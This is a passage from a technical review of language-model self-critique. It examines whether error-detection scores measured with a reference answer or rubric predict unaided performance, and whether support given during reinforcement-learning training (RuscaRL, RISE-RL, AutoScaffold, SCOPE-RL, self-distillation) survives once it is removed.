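Seven of the twelve models scored at least 90% with the reference answer. Among those seven, the rank correlation between aided and unaided scores is about 0.7, down from 0.91 for all twelve, and is no longer statistically significant with so few models. Their scores fell by similar amounts without the reference answer, between 14 and 18 points, so subtracting the average fall from each aided score predicts the unaided score with an average error of 1.2 points. This is only 0.7 points better than predicting the group's average unaided score for every model, which gives an average error of 1.9 points.

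The ceiling effect was even stronger in Yeadon and colleagues' physics experiment. Given the certified answer, each of the eight checkers flagged between 85.5% and 98.8% of the solutions whose final answer was wrong. Qwen3-32B flagged 96.2% and Fable 5 flagged 98.8%, a difference of about two solutions. Without the answer, Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy was 0.53, compared with 0.84 for Fable 5.

Help can make judges harder to tell apart in other tasks too. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports how often 11 open models gave the same verdict when they judged responses to instructions. On average, two judges agreed 76.6% of the time without a reference response and 81.4% with one. Some of this increase is expected, because judges that are right more often also agree more often. Even so, the increase leaves fewer disagreements that could distinguish the judges.

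Scores can also bunch at the bottom. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), a study of answers about a type of solar cell, Qwen3-14B scored higher than Qwen3-8B with the answer key (a kappa of 0.67 against 0.62) but lower without it (0.09 against 0.11). Both unaided scores are close to the zero expected from chance, and the gap between them is about the size of the uncertainty in each, so the reversal may not be real. Claude Opus scored 0.56 without the key. The unaided test clearly separates Claude Opus from the two Qwen models but can't reliably rank the Qwen models against each other.

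### Does more revealing help make the score less informative?

The student experiments raised the possibility that more revealing help makes a score a poorer guide to unaided ability. Ma and colleagues' experiment allows a rough test of this idea, because it covered every combination of help:

| Help | Rank correlation with unaided score: average error | Rank correlation with unaided score: ranking of proofs |
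|---|---|---|
| Reference solution only | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Marking scheme only | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Both | 0.83 | 0.37 |

The correlations fall on both measures as the help increases. The drop in the second column is probably another ceiling effect. The models' agreement with the experts' ranking ranged from 0.10 to 0.44 with no help, but only from 0.43 to 0.53 with both kinds of help. Five repeated runs of o3 alone typically differed by about 0.02, so some of the aided ranks may be due to chance.

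Srivatsa and colleagues found a similar decline. In one condition, each model first rewrote the reference solution to follow the pupil's own method, changing as little as possible, so that the two solutions matched almost line by line. It then used the rewritten solution to find the pupil's first mistake. On the school problems, five of the six models scored between 61% and 65%, although their unaided scores had ranged from 43% to 55%. The rank correlation between aided and unaided scores was 0.54, compared with 0.94 when the models used the ordinary reference solution. On the harder problems, the decline was much smaller, to 0.89.

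The sixth model, Qwen2.5-72B-Math, scored 19% on the school problems with this help and 45% without any. It often left the pupil's mistake in the rewritten solution and then added false steps to reach the right final answer. In one example, it could solve the step correctly when given the problem by itself. Its low aided score reflects a failure to use the help, which an unaided test would not have shown.

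These comparisons all involve six models, so a change in a couple of ranks can change a correlation a lot. They fit the idea that a score is less informative when the help is revealing, but they are too few to establish it.

An experimenter can also design an aided test so that comparing answers doesn't help. In one condition of the physics experiment, checkers gave a verdict and then saw the certified answer. When it matched the solution's answer, a good checker should withdraw its objections to sound solutions and keep those to solutions with a mistake in the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues measured the difference between how often checkers withdrew each kind of objection, after allowing for how often they change their minds anyway. Across the eight checkers, this difference had a rank correlation of 0.64 with unaided balanced accuracy.

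That is encouraging, but a correlation across eight models has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant. Fable 5 had the largest difference, and each of its two rates came from fewer than ten solutions.

### Are they the same errors?

Aided and unaided scores can also agree even when the model finds different errors with help than without it. A model might find errors 1 to 40 out of 100 without help and errors 21 to 100 with it. Its detection rate would double, but with help it would miss 20 errors that it found alone.

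Yeadon and colleagues' results suggest that, when the final answer is wrong, giving a checker the true answer seldom makes it miss an error it can find unaided. Checkers that had located the exact error without help almost always still flagged the solution when they had the true answer, though they may not have named the same step.

If a checker found an error with help, we can be less sure that it would have found the error alone. The checkers flagged about 95% of the wrong-answer solutions with the certified answer and about 65% without it. If they kept nearly all of their unaided flags, they would have flagged roughly two-thirds of the same errors alone, but we can't tell which ones from the aided result.

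A low aided score usually means a low unaided score too, since a checker that misses an error when shown the answer will rarely find that error alone. The unaided score is more uncertain when the aided score is high. There are exceptions, such as Qwen2.5-72B-Math, and the rule is weaker for solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, because some checkers withdrew correct objections to these solutions after seeing that the answers matched.

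### Measuring how much help a learner needs

Defenders of aided scores can cite a long tradition in psychology that draws on Vygotsky's view that guided performance shows what a child is ready to learn. Pea describes how Ann Brown, who helped design reciprocal teaching, and her colleagues turned this view into a testing method called dynamic assessment.

In their version, a child first tries a problem alone. After each wrong response, the tester gives the next hint from a prepared list, which starts with general advice and ends with detailed steps. The score is the number of hints the child needs, so a lower score is better.

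Joseph Campione, Brown, Roberta Ferrara and other colleagues used such tests in the 1980s to predict how much children would improve between a first test and a later one. The number of hints predicted this improvement better than the children's unaided scores on the first test did. This is good evidence that performance with help can contain information that an unaided score does not.

An aided score can predict how much someone will learn without predicting how well they currently do unaided. Suppose two children each solve three problems out of ten alone. One then needs two hints per problem and the other needs six. After some lessons, the first child solves eight problems alone and the second solves five. The hint count correctly predicted who would learn more, even though the children were equally good without help when the hints were counted. It could improve on their initial unaided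 scores as a predictor only because it didn't reproduce them.

A model with fixed weights doesn't improve between tests, so its aided score can't predict a later gain. Someone about to use the model wants to know how well it finds errors now.

Counting hints could still be a good way to test models. The first attempt in a dynamic assessment is unaided, so the method records what the learner can do alone, and then how much help each remaining problem requires. A model that finds an error after "check your work" is more useful than one that needs the reference solution, even if both eventually find it. However, an average number of hints can be hard to interpret because hints are not equal units. Going from no help to "your answer is wrong" may make a much bigger or smaller difference than going from there to the correct answer.

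Predicting the unaided score is also of little practical use to researchers who can run the aided test. They already have the solutions, the answer key and the list of true errors, so they can run the unaided test just by removing the reference from the prompt and paying for the extra model calls. Prediction mostly matters to readers of published results, who can't rerun the experiment themselves.

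### An experiment that could answer the question

The existing results are too limited to show how well aided scores predict unaided self-critique. They suggest that an aided test can separate strong models from very weak ones, but they give little reason to trust it for choosing between strong ones. Most of the models were also checking answers they hadn't written. Some models are more lenient than others towards their own answers, so the ranking could change again when models check their own work.

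A better experiment would start by having each model solve problems hard enough to produce, say, 200 wrong solutions. The researchers would mix these with 200 of the model's correct solutions to measure false alarms. With 200 errors per model, a difference of about 10 points between two models' detection rates would usually be more than chance. Experts would have to check both the solutions and the answer key, since keys for hard problems often contain errors.

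The model should write its solution in separate steps, so that the researchers can score how well it locates errors. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* describes a suitable method, in which the model writes one observation, calculation or deduction at a time. It is then instructed to look for the first step that doesn't follow from the problem and the earlier steps, without solving the problem again.

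The researchers would then copy the conversation in which the model gave each answer and end every copy with a different kind of help. This keeps the model in the position of reviewing its own work and prevents help in one review from affecting another. Some kinds of help give away part of the task, so they allow fewer measurements:

| Help in the review | What the researchers can score |
|---|---|
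| None beyond "check your work" | Detection, false alarms and localisation |
| General criteria | Detection, false alarms and localisation |
| Marking scheme for the problem | Detection, false alarms and localisation |
| Reference answer or reference solution | Detection, false alarms and localisation |
| "Your answer is wrong" | Localisation and correction |
| The error's location | Explanation and correction |

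Some copies would contain a false reference. For a wrong solution, this would be the model's own wrong answer, presented as correct. For a sound solution, it would be a plausible wrong answer from another model. These cases would need a separate score to show how far each model's aided verdicts depend on matching the solution's answer to the reference. This dependence can vary widely. Among Yeadon and colleagues' checkers, the drop in flagging ranged from 20 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 81 for Llama 3.3 70B.

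Researchers should run each review several times, because a model may find an error on one attempt and miss it on the next with the same prompt. Without repeats, they could mistake this variation for an effect of the scaffolding.

Testing models only on their own errors is also a problem because stronger models tend to make mistakes that are harder to find. A strong model could score lower than a weak one even if it is better at checking. Every model should therefore also review a shared set of solutions by other models. If the two sets rank the models differently, researchers can check whether harder errors or leniency toward their own work explains the difference.

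To test prediction properly, researchers would need to work out the correction to the aided score from half of the models and apply it to the other half. They should also compare the aided score with a simpler predictor, such as how many of the original problems each model solved. If the simpler predictor predicts the unaided score equally well, the aided score indicates only which models are generally capable.

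The experiment would need many more models than anyone has used so far. With 12 models, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value between about 0.04 and 0.87. With 50, the range narrows to about 0.39 to 0.75. Fifty versions of a few closely related models would narrow it less, since they are likely to share strengths and blind spots.

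## Does an ability trained with support survive its removal?

Training changes a model's weights, so help given during training can still affect the model after the help ends. This makes training the natural place to try fading on language models, and several research groups have tried it, some citing Wood, Bruner and Ross as their inspiration. Most of their experiments measure how well the trained model answers questions, and only a few train models to criticise answers.

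### Why help is useful during training

Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. Most use a version in which the model attempts each task several times and the training program compares each reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing.

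Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScaffold*, calculate how often a group will contain both successes and failures. If each of *G* attempts succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of a mixed group is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

With eight attempts per group, the chance of a mixed group, with both successes and failures, is about 8% when the model succeeds 1% of the time and 99% when it succeeds half the time. Help that raises the success rate from 1% to 50% therefore makes almost every group useful. But at a 99% success rate, the chance of a mixed group is back to 8%. Too much help can stop a model learning, just as too hard a task can, which is a reason to reduce the help as the model improves.

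### Rubrics that disappear from the prompt

*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuscaRL, a method that applies fading to open-ended tasks such as answering health questions. Each question has its own rubric. For a request to introduce reinforcement learning, an answer might earn 3 points for a logical structure and 6 for explaining the key elements, but lose 7 for confusing two of them. A second language model checks which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the total divided by the points available. An answer that meets both positive criteria but confuses two elements would get (3 + 6 − 7)/9, or about 0.22.

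Training on one question works as follows:

1. The model writes eight answers. For the first, the prompt contains the whole rubric. For the others, it contains a smaller and smaller share (6/7, 5/7 and so on), down to nothing for the eighth.
2. The second model marks all eight answers against the full rubric.
3. The training program makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. It does this as though every prompt had contained only the question, so that the model learns to write the better answers without the rubric.
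4. As training continues, the program multiplies all the shares by a number that falls from 1 to 0 along an S-shaped curve.

In the main configuration, that number is 1/(1 + e^(125(t − 0.2))), where *t* is the fraction of training completed. It is 0.92 when training is 18% complete, 0.5 at 20% and 0.08 at 22%. Most of the fading therefore happens within about 4% of the training run, which a classroom teacher would probably call a sudden stop. The model spends more than three quarters of the run with no rubric. Slower schedules that Zhou and colleagues tried, including a steady decline over the whole run, did worse. They suggest that prolonged help makes the model rely on the rubric instead of attending to the question.

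They tested the method on 500 health conversations that they had kept out of training. The table gives the results for two versions of a Qwen model, one already trained to follow instructions and one not:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 8.5 |
| Rubric used for marking only | 52.0 | 42.0 |
| Whole rubric in every prompt throughout | 36.8 | 21.7 |
| Rubric faded from the prompts | 56.4 | 46.3 |

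Keeping the rubric in every prompt was 15 to 20 points worse than never including it. Some of that gap could be because this method also gave all eight answers the same amount of help. But when Zhou and colleagues compared different fading schedules, constant support again did much worse.

The advantage of fading over no support is smaller, at about 4 points. It nearly disappeared when the models were first trained on example answers from GPT-4.1. The instruction-trained model then scored 56.9 with fading and 55.5 with no support, while the other model did slightly worse with fading (35.4 against 36.5). These results are strong evidence against permanent support, but weaker evidence for putting the rubric in the prompt at all.

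### A reproduction in which fading did worse

In *RISE-RL*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) reproduced RuscaRL with Qwen3 models of 4 and 14 billion parameters. They describe two of the training runs in detail, one on writing and one on chat. In both, rewards were fairly high while the prompts contained rubrics, then dropped abruptly after about step 100 of 500, when most of the support ended. Rewards gradually recovered but never returned to the level they had reached with rubrics.

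The drop doesn't prove that the training failed. A model with the rubric in its prompt knows what the marker wants, so the early rewards are aided scores. They could fall when the rubric goes even if the model has learned a lot. A fairer test is to compare the finished model with one that trained without rubrics in its prompts. Hou and colleagues did this on eight tests, with no help in any of them:

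| Training | Average score, 4B model | Average score, 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 57.1 |
| Rubric used for marking only | 56.2 | 67.2 |
| RuscaRL | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| RISE-RL, their own method | 57.5 | 70.5 |

RuscaRL scored 8 points lower than training without support and barely higher than no training. On a creative writing test, it lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 64.9 to 42.8.

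The two studies got opposite results even with similar models on the same health benchmark. In the original experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 56.5 with fading and 49.6 without. In the reproduction, the scores were 43.5 with fading and 52.0 without.

This could be because the studies used different releases of the model, different training questions and different marking models. Hou and colleagues also gave RuscaRL its original training settings but used other settings for the unsupported model, so their reproduction doesn't isolate the effect of support. The timing of the fading may matter too. In the original study, its midpoint ranged from 10% to 30% of the way through training, depending on the model, so a schedule that suits one model could harm another. At the very least, the benefit of fading doesn't hold reliably across training setups.

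RISE-RL gives help more selectively. The model first writes a batch of answers to a question without help. The program then picks up to five criteria that those answers often missed, giving priority to the most important, and adds them to the prompt for a second batch. The model learns from the helped answers only if they score above the average unhelped answer. Helped answers are handled in a separate part of the training objective, so an unhelped answer is never rated lower merely because a helped one was better. All help ends at a chosen step in training.

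Hou and colleagues varied that step while training the larger model on health questions:

| When help ended | Average score on three medical tests |
|---|---|
| No help given | 70.9 |
| Step 20 | 72.0 |
| Step 40 | 72.4 |
| Step 60 | 73.1 |
| Step 100 | 72.0 |
| Help never ended | 71.1 |

This is a better test of temporary help than the comparison between methods, because only the timing changes. Temporary help did best and permanent help was hardly better than none, but the differences are only a point or two. Hou and colleagues tested each trained model three times, which doesn't show how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training. The help also stopped all at once, so the experiment provides no evidence that withdrawing it gradually would work better.

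### Fitting the help to the learner

A fixed timetable is a crude version of what the tutor did in the block-building study, where each intervention depended on what the child had just done. AutoScaffold comes closer by having GPT-5.5 examine a smaller model's successes and failures every ten training steps and write advice for each type of task. GPT-5.5 then compares how the smaller model performs on reserved tasks under the new advice, the old advice and no advice before deciding which to use.

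One test was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. When the model kept putting away only one of two objects, GPT-5.5 added advice about finding the second. GPT-5.5 gave less advice on cleaning tasks because the model was already doing well and the advice made little difference. About halfway through one run, GPT-5.5 almost stopped giving advice, then brought it back for the two-object tasks, which were still difficult.

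Zhang and colleagues tested every version of the trained model without advice:

| Advice during training | Success on household tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 86.7% |
| Adapted, and present at most about half the time | 93.9% |
| Adapted, but always present | 86.0% |
| Adapted, but not tested before use | 79.8% |
| A fixed set from another project | 78.6% |

The model did best when it also practised without advice. Untested or unsuitable advice was worse than none. However, the fixed set of advice was written for a different model, so its poor result isn't due only to being fixed. The benefit was much smaller in mathematics, where adapted help raised average accuracy from 68.7% to 70.1%.

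*SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses another kind of help. A second model breaks a hard problem into sub-questions that lead up to the original one. The model being trained sees the sub-questions, but only the marking program has the answers, so the model can't copy them. Each sub-answer earns credit only if all the earlier ones are right, so the model can't collect rewards by guessing the later ones.

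The learner gets this help only on problems that it solves in fewer than half of its unaided attempts. In a second stage, it returns to the original problems and is rewarded more for reasoning that is correct, useful and concise. Average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests was 55.8% with ordinary training, 65.9% after the first stage and 66.4% after both. The tests contained no sub-questions, so the improvement from the first stage survived their removal. Average accuracy was only 58.5% when the learner got sub-questions for every problem, which is further evidence that it should get help only on the problems where it needs it.

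These experiments show that help during training can improve the quality of a model's unaided answers, but they don't measure self-critique. A model that trains with a rubric may learn what a good answer contains and still be no better at noticing when its own answer falls short.

### A teacher that has seen the solution

On-policy self-distillation brings the reference solution into training more directly. One model acts as both student and teacher. The student is given only the problem and writes a solution. The teacher is also given the reference solution, and at each point in the student's work it calculates how likely every possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This is meant to teach the student to avoid mistaken steps, since the teacher should give them low probability.

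*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a variation in which the teacher also sees the student's completed attempt. The student learns to predict, before seeing any attempt, what the teacher would say with hindsight might go wrong. Adding this to ordinary self-distillation raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on three mathematics tests from 39.7% to 56.9%. The model doesn't have to write out any predictions during the tests, so this is a gain in solving problems and doesn't show that the model became better at finding errors in finished work.

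In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) checked whether the teacher in self-distillation reacts to mistakes. They marked the faulty sentences in wrong solutions to logic puzzles and mathematics problems, then measured how much the reference solution changed the teacher's probabilities at those sentences. The change was barely different from the change at sound sentences. Even averaged over a whole solution, the change didn't reliably distinguish right solutions from wrong ones to the same problem.

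Their explanation is that finding an error requires comparing the two solutions and searching for where they diverge, which a teacher that only assigns probabilities to the next token never does. They therefore first had a model with access to the reference solution write a critique that quoted each faulty sentence and explained the mistake. When the teacher received this critique in place of the reference solution, its probabilities changed much more at the errors. The teacher also became more likely to predict words such as "Wait" and "But", which models often use when they start to correct themselves.

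Many of the critiques were poor, even with a reference solution available. Qwen3-1.7B quoted something within five sentences of a real error in only 18% to 21% of its own wrong solutions, depending on the type of problem. GPT-5.2 did so in 57% to 67% of the same solutions. Even by this lenient standard, a reference solution is not enough for a weak model to locate its mistakes reliably.

### Continuing from a critique

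Maniparambil and colleagues also tested whether such critiques help a model correct a solution. They took 55 wrong attempts by Olmo-3-32B-Think, an open model, at 39 hard mathematics problems, 19 of which it had failed in all eight tries. The model then critiqued each wrong attempt with access to the reference solution. The researchers cut the attempt off at the first sentence the critique flagged, inserted the critique with a cue to correct the reasoning, and had the model continue from there eight times.

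For comparison, they cut the attempts at a fixed depth and inserted only the cue. On the 19 problems that the model had never solved, the success rate was 4.3% with the cue alone and 9.3% with the critique. Across all 39 problems, the rates were 10.9% and 13.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The critique roughly doubled the success rate on the hardest problems, but more than nine in ten continuations still failed. The model both read the critique and restarted from a point the critique determined, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Tyen and colleagues had already found that restarting from the true error repairs more answers than restarting at random, so some of the gain may come from the choice of restart point.

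Maniparambil and colleagues state that this is "not unaided self-correction", because the model could see the reference solution when it wrote each critique. The critiques could therefore include information from the solution that the model would not have found alone.

The researchers also used the critiques in training, on a set of 320 logic puzzles. This improved accuracy on puzzles unlike those in training more than ordinary reinforcement learning or self-distillation with the reference solution. Critiques the model wrote itself produced most of the gain that a stronger critic's did. The researchers describe this evidence as small in scale. It also again measures how well the model solves puzzles, not how well it critiques, and a model could learn a lot from critiques written with the answer in view but still be unable to write good ones without it.

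### Training the critic itself

*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) targets the missing ability more directly. Its method, SCRIT, has a model critique solutions by comparing them with reference solutions, then trains the model on those critiques to make it a better critic. The reference solutions serve as a scaffold for producing the training data, and no human or stronger model has to write the critiques.

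The study reports improvements in error detection and in critique-correction accuracy (whether a critique leads to a correct solution). These improvements appeared in both mathematics and science, and grew with more training data and larger models.

Better error detection is the more relevant of the two results. It is evidence that the ability survived only if the trained critic works without the reference solution and its false-alarm rate does not rise along with its detection rate. SCRIT also depends on problems with verifiable solutions, so success on them would not show that the critic works on questions whose answers nobody can check. Success at criticising solutions in general also would not show that a model can overcome the leniency many models have towards their own work.

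DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closer to unaided self-critique. Shao and colleagues trained one model to write proofs and assess them. Their training has four parts:

- A verifier learns to identify problems in proofs and score them.
- A further check, called meta-verification, examines whether the problems that the verifier reports are real. This is a direct attempt to reduce false alarms.
- The model that writes the proofs earns rewards for examining its own reasoning and fixing any problems before it finishes.
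- As the proofs become harder to check, the researchers spend more computation on verification to label them automatically, and use those labels to improve the verifier.

Training alternates between improving the verifier and using it to improve the proof-writer. When the finished model revises a proof, it works from its own assessment and general criteria that any user could supply, without a reference solution, so the test is unaided for practical purposes.

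Shao and colleagues report strong results in competition mathematics and conclude that models can develop "meaningful self-evaluation abilities", though they say significant challenges remain. The results are encouraging because a model that gave every proof full marks would stop after its first attempt and gain nothing from revision.

Competition results are still indirect evidence about error-finding, because a model that writes better first drafts will score higher even if it judges them no better than before. Distinguishing better drafting from better error-finding would require measuring the model's detection and false-alarm rates on its own proofs before and after the training, preferably on proofs of similar difficulty.

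Unlike RuscaRL, DeepSeekMath-V2 also lets the model learn from the verifier's judgment through the reward, without seeing it in the prompt when it assesses a proof, so there is no prompt support to fade. SCOPE-RL hides its sub-answers from the learner in the same way, and using a rubric only for marking worked well in both studies of RuscaRL. For a developer who wants a model to find its errors unaided, using the answer only for marking may be safer than showing it to the model and relying on fading to remove the dependence.
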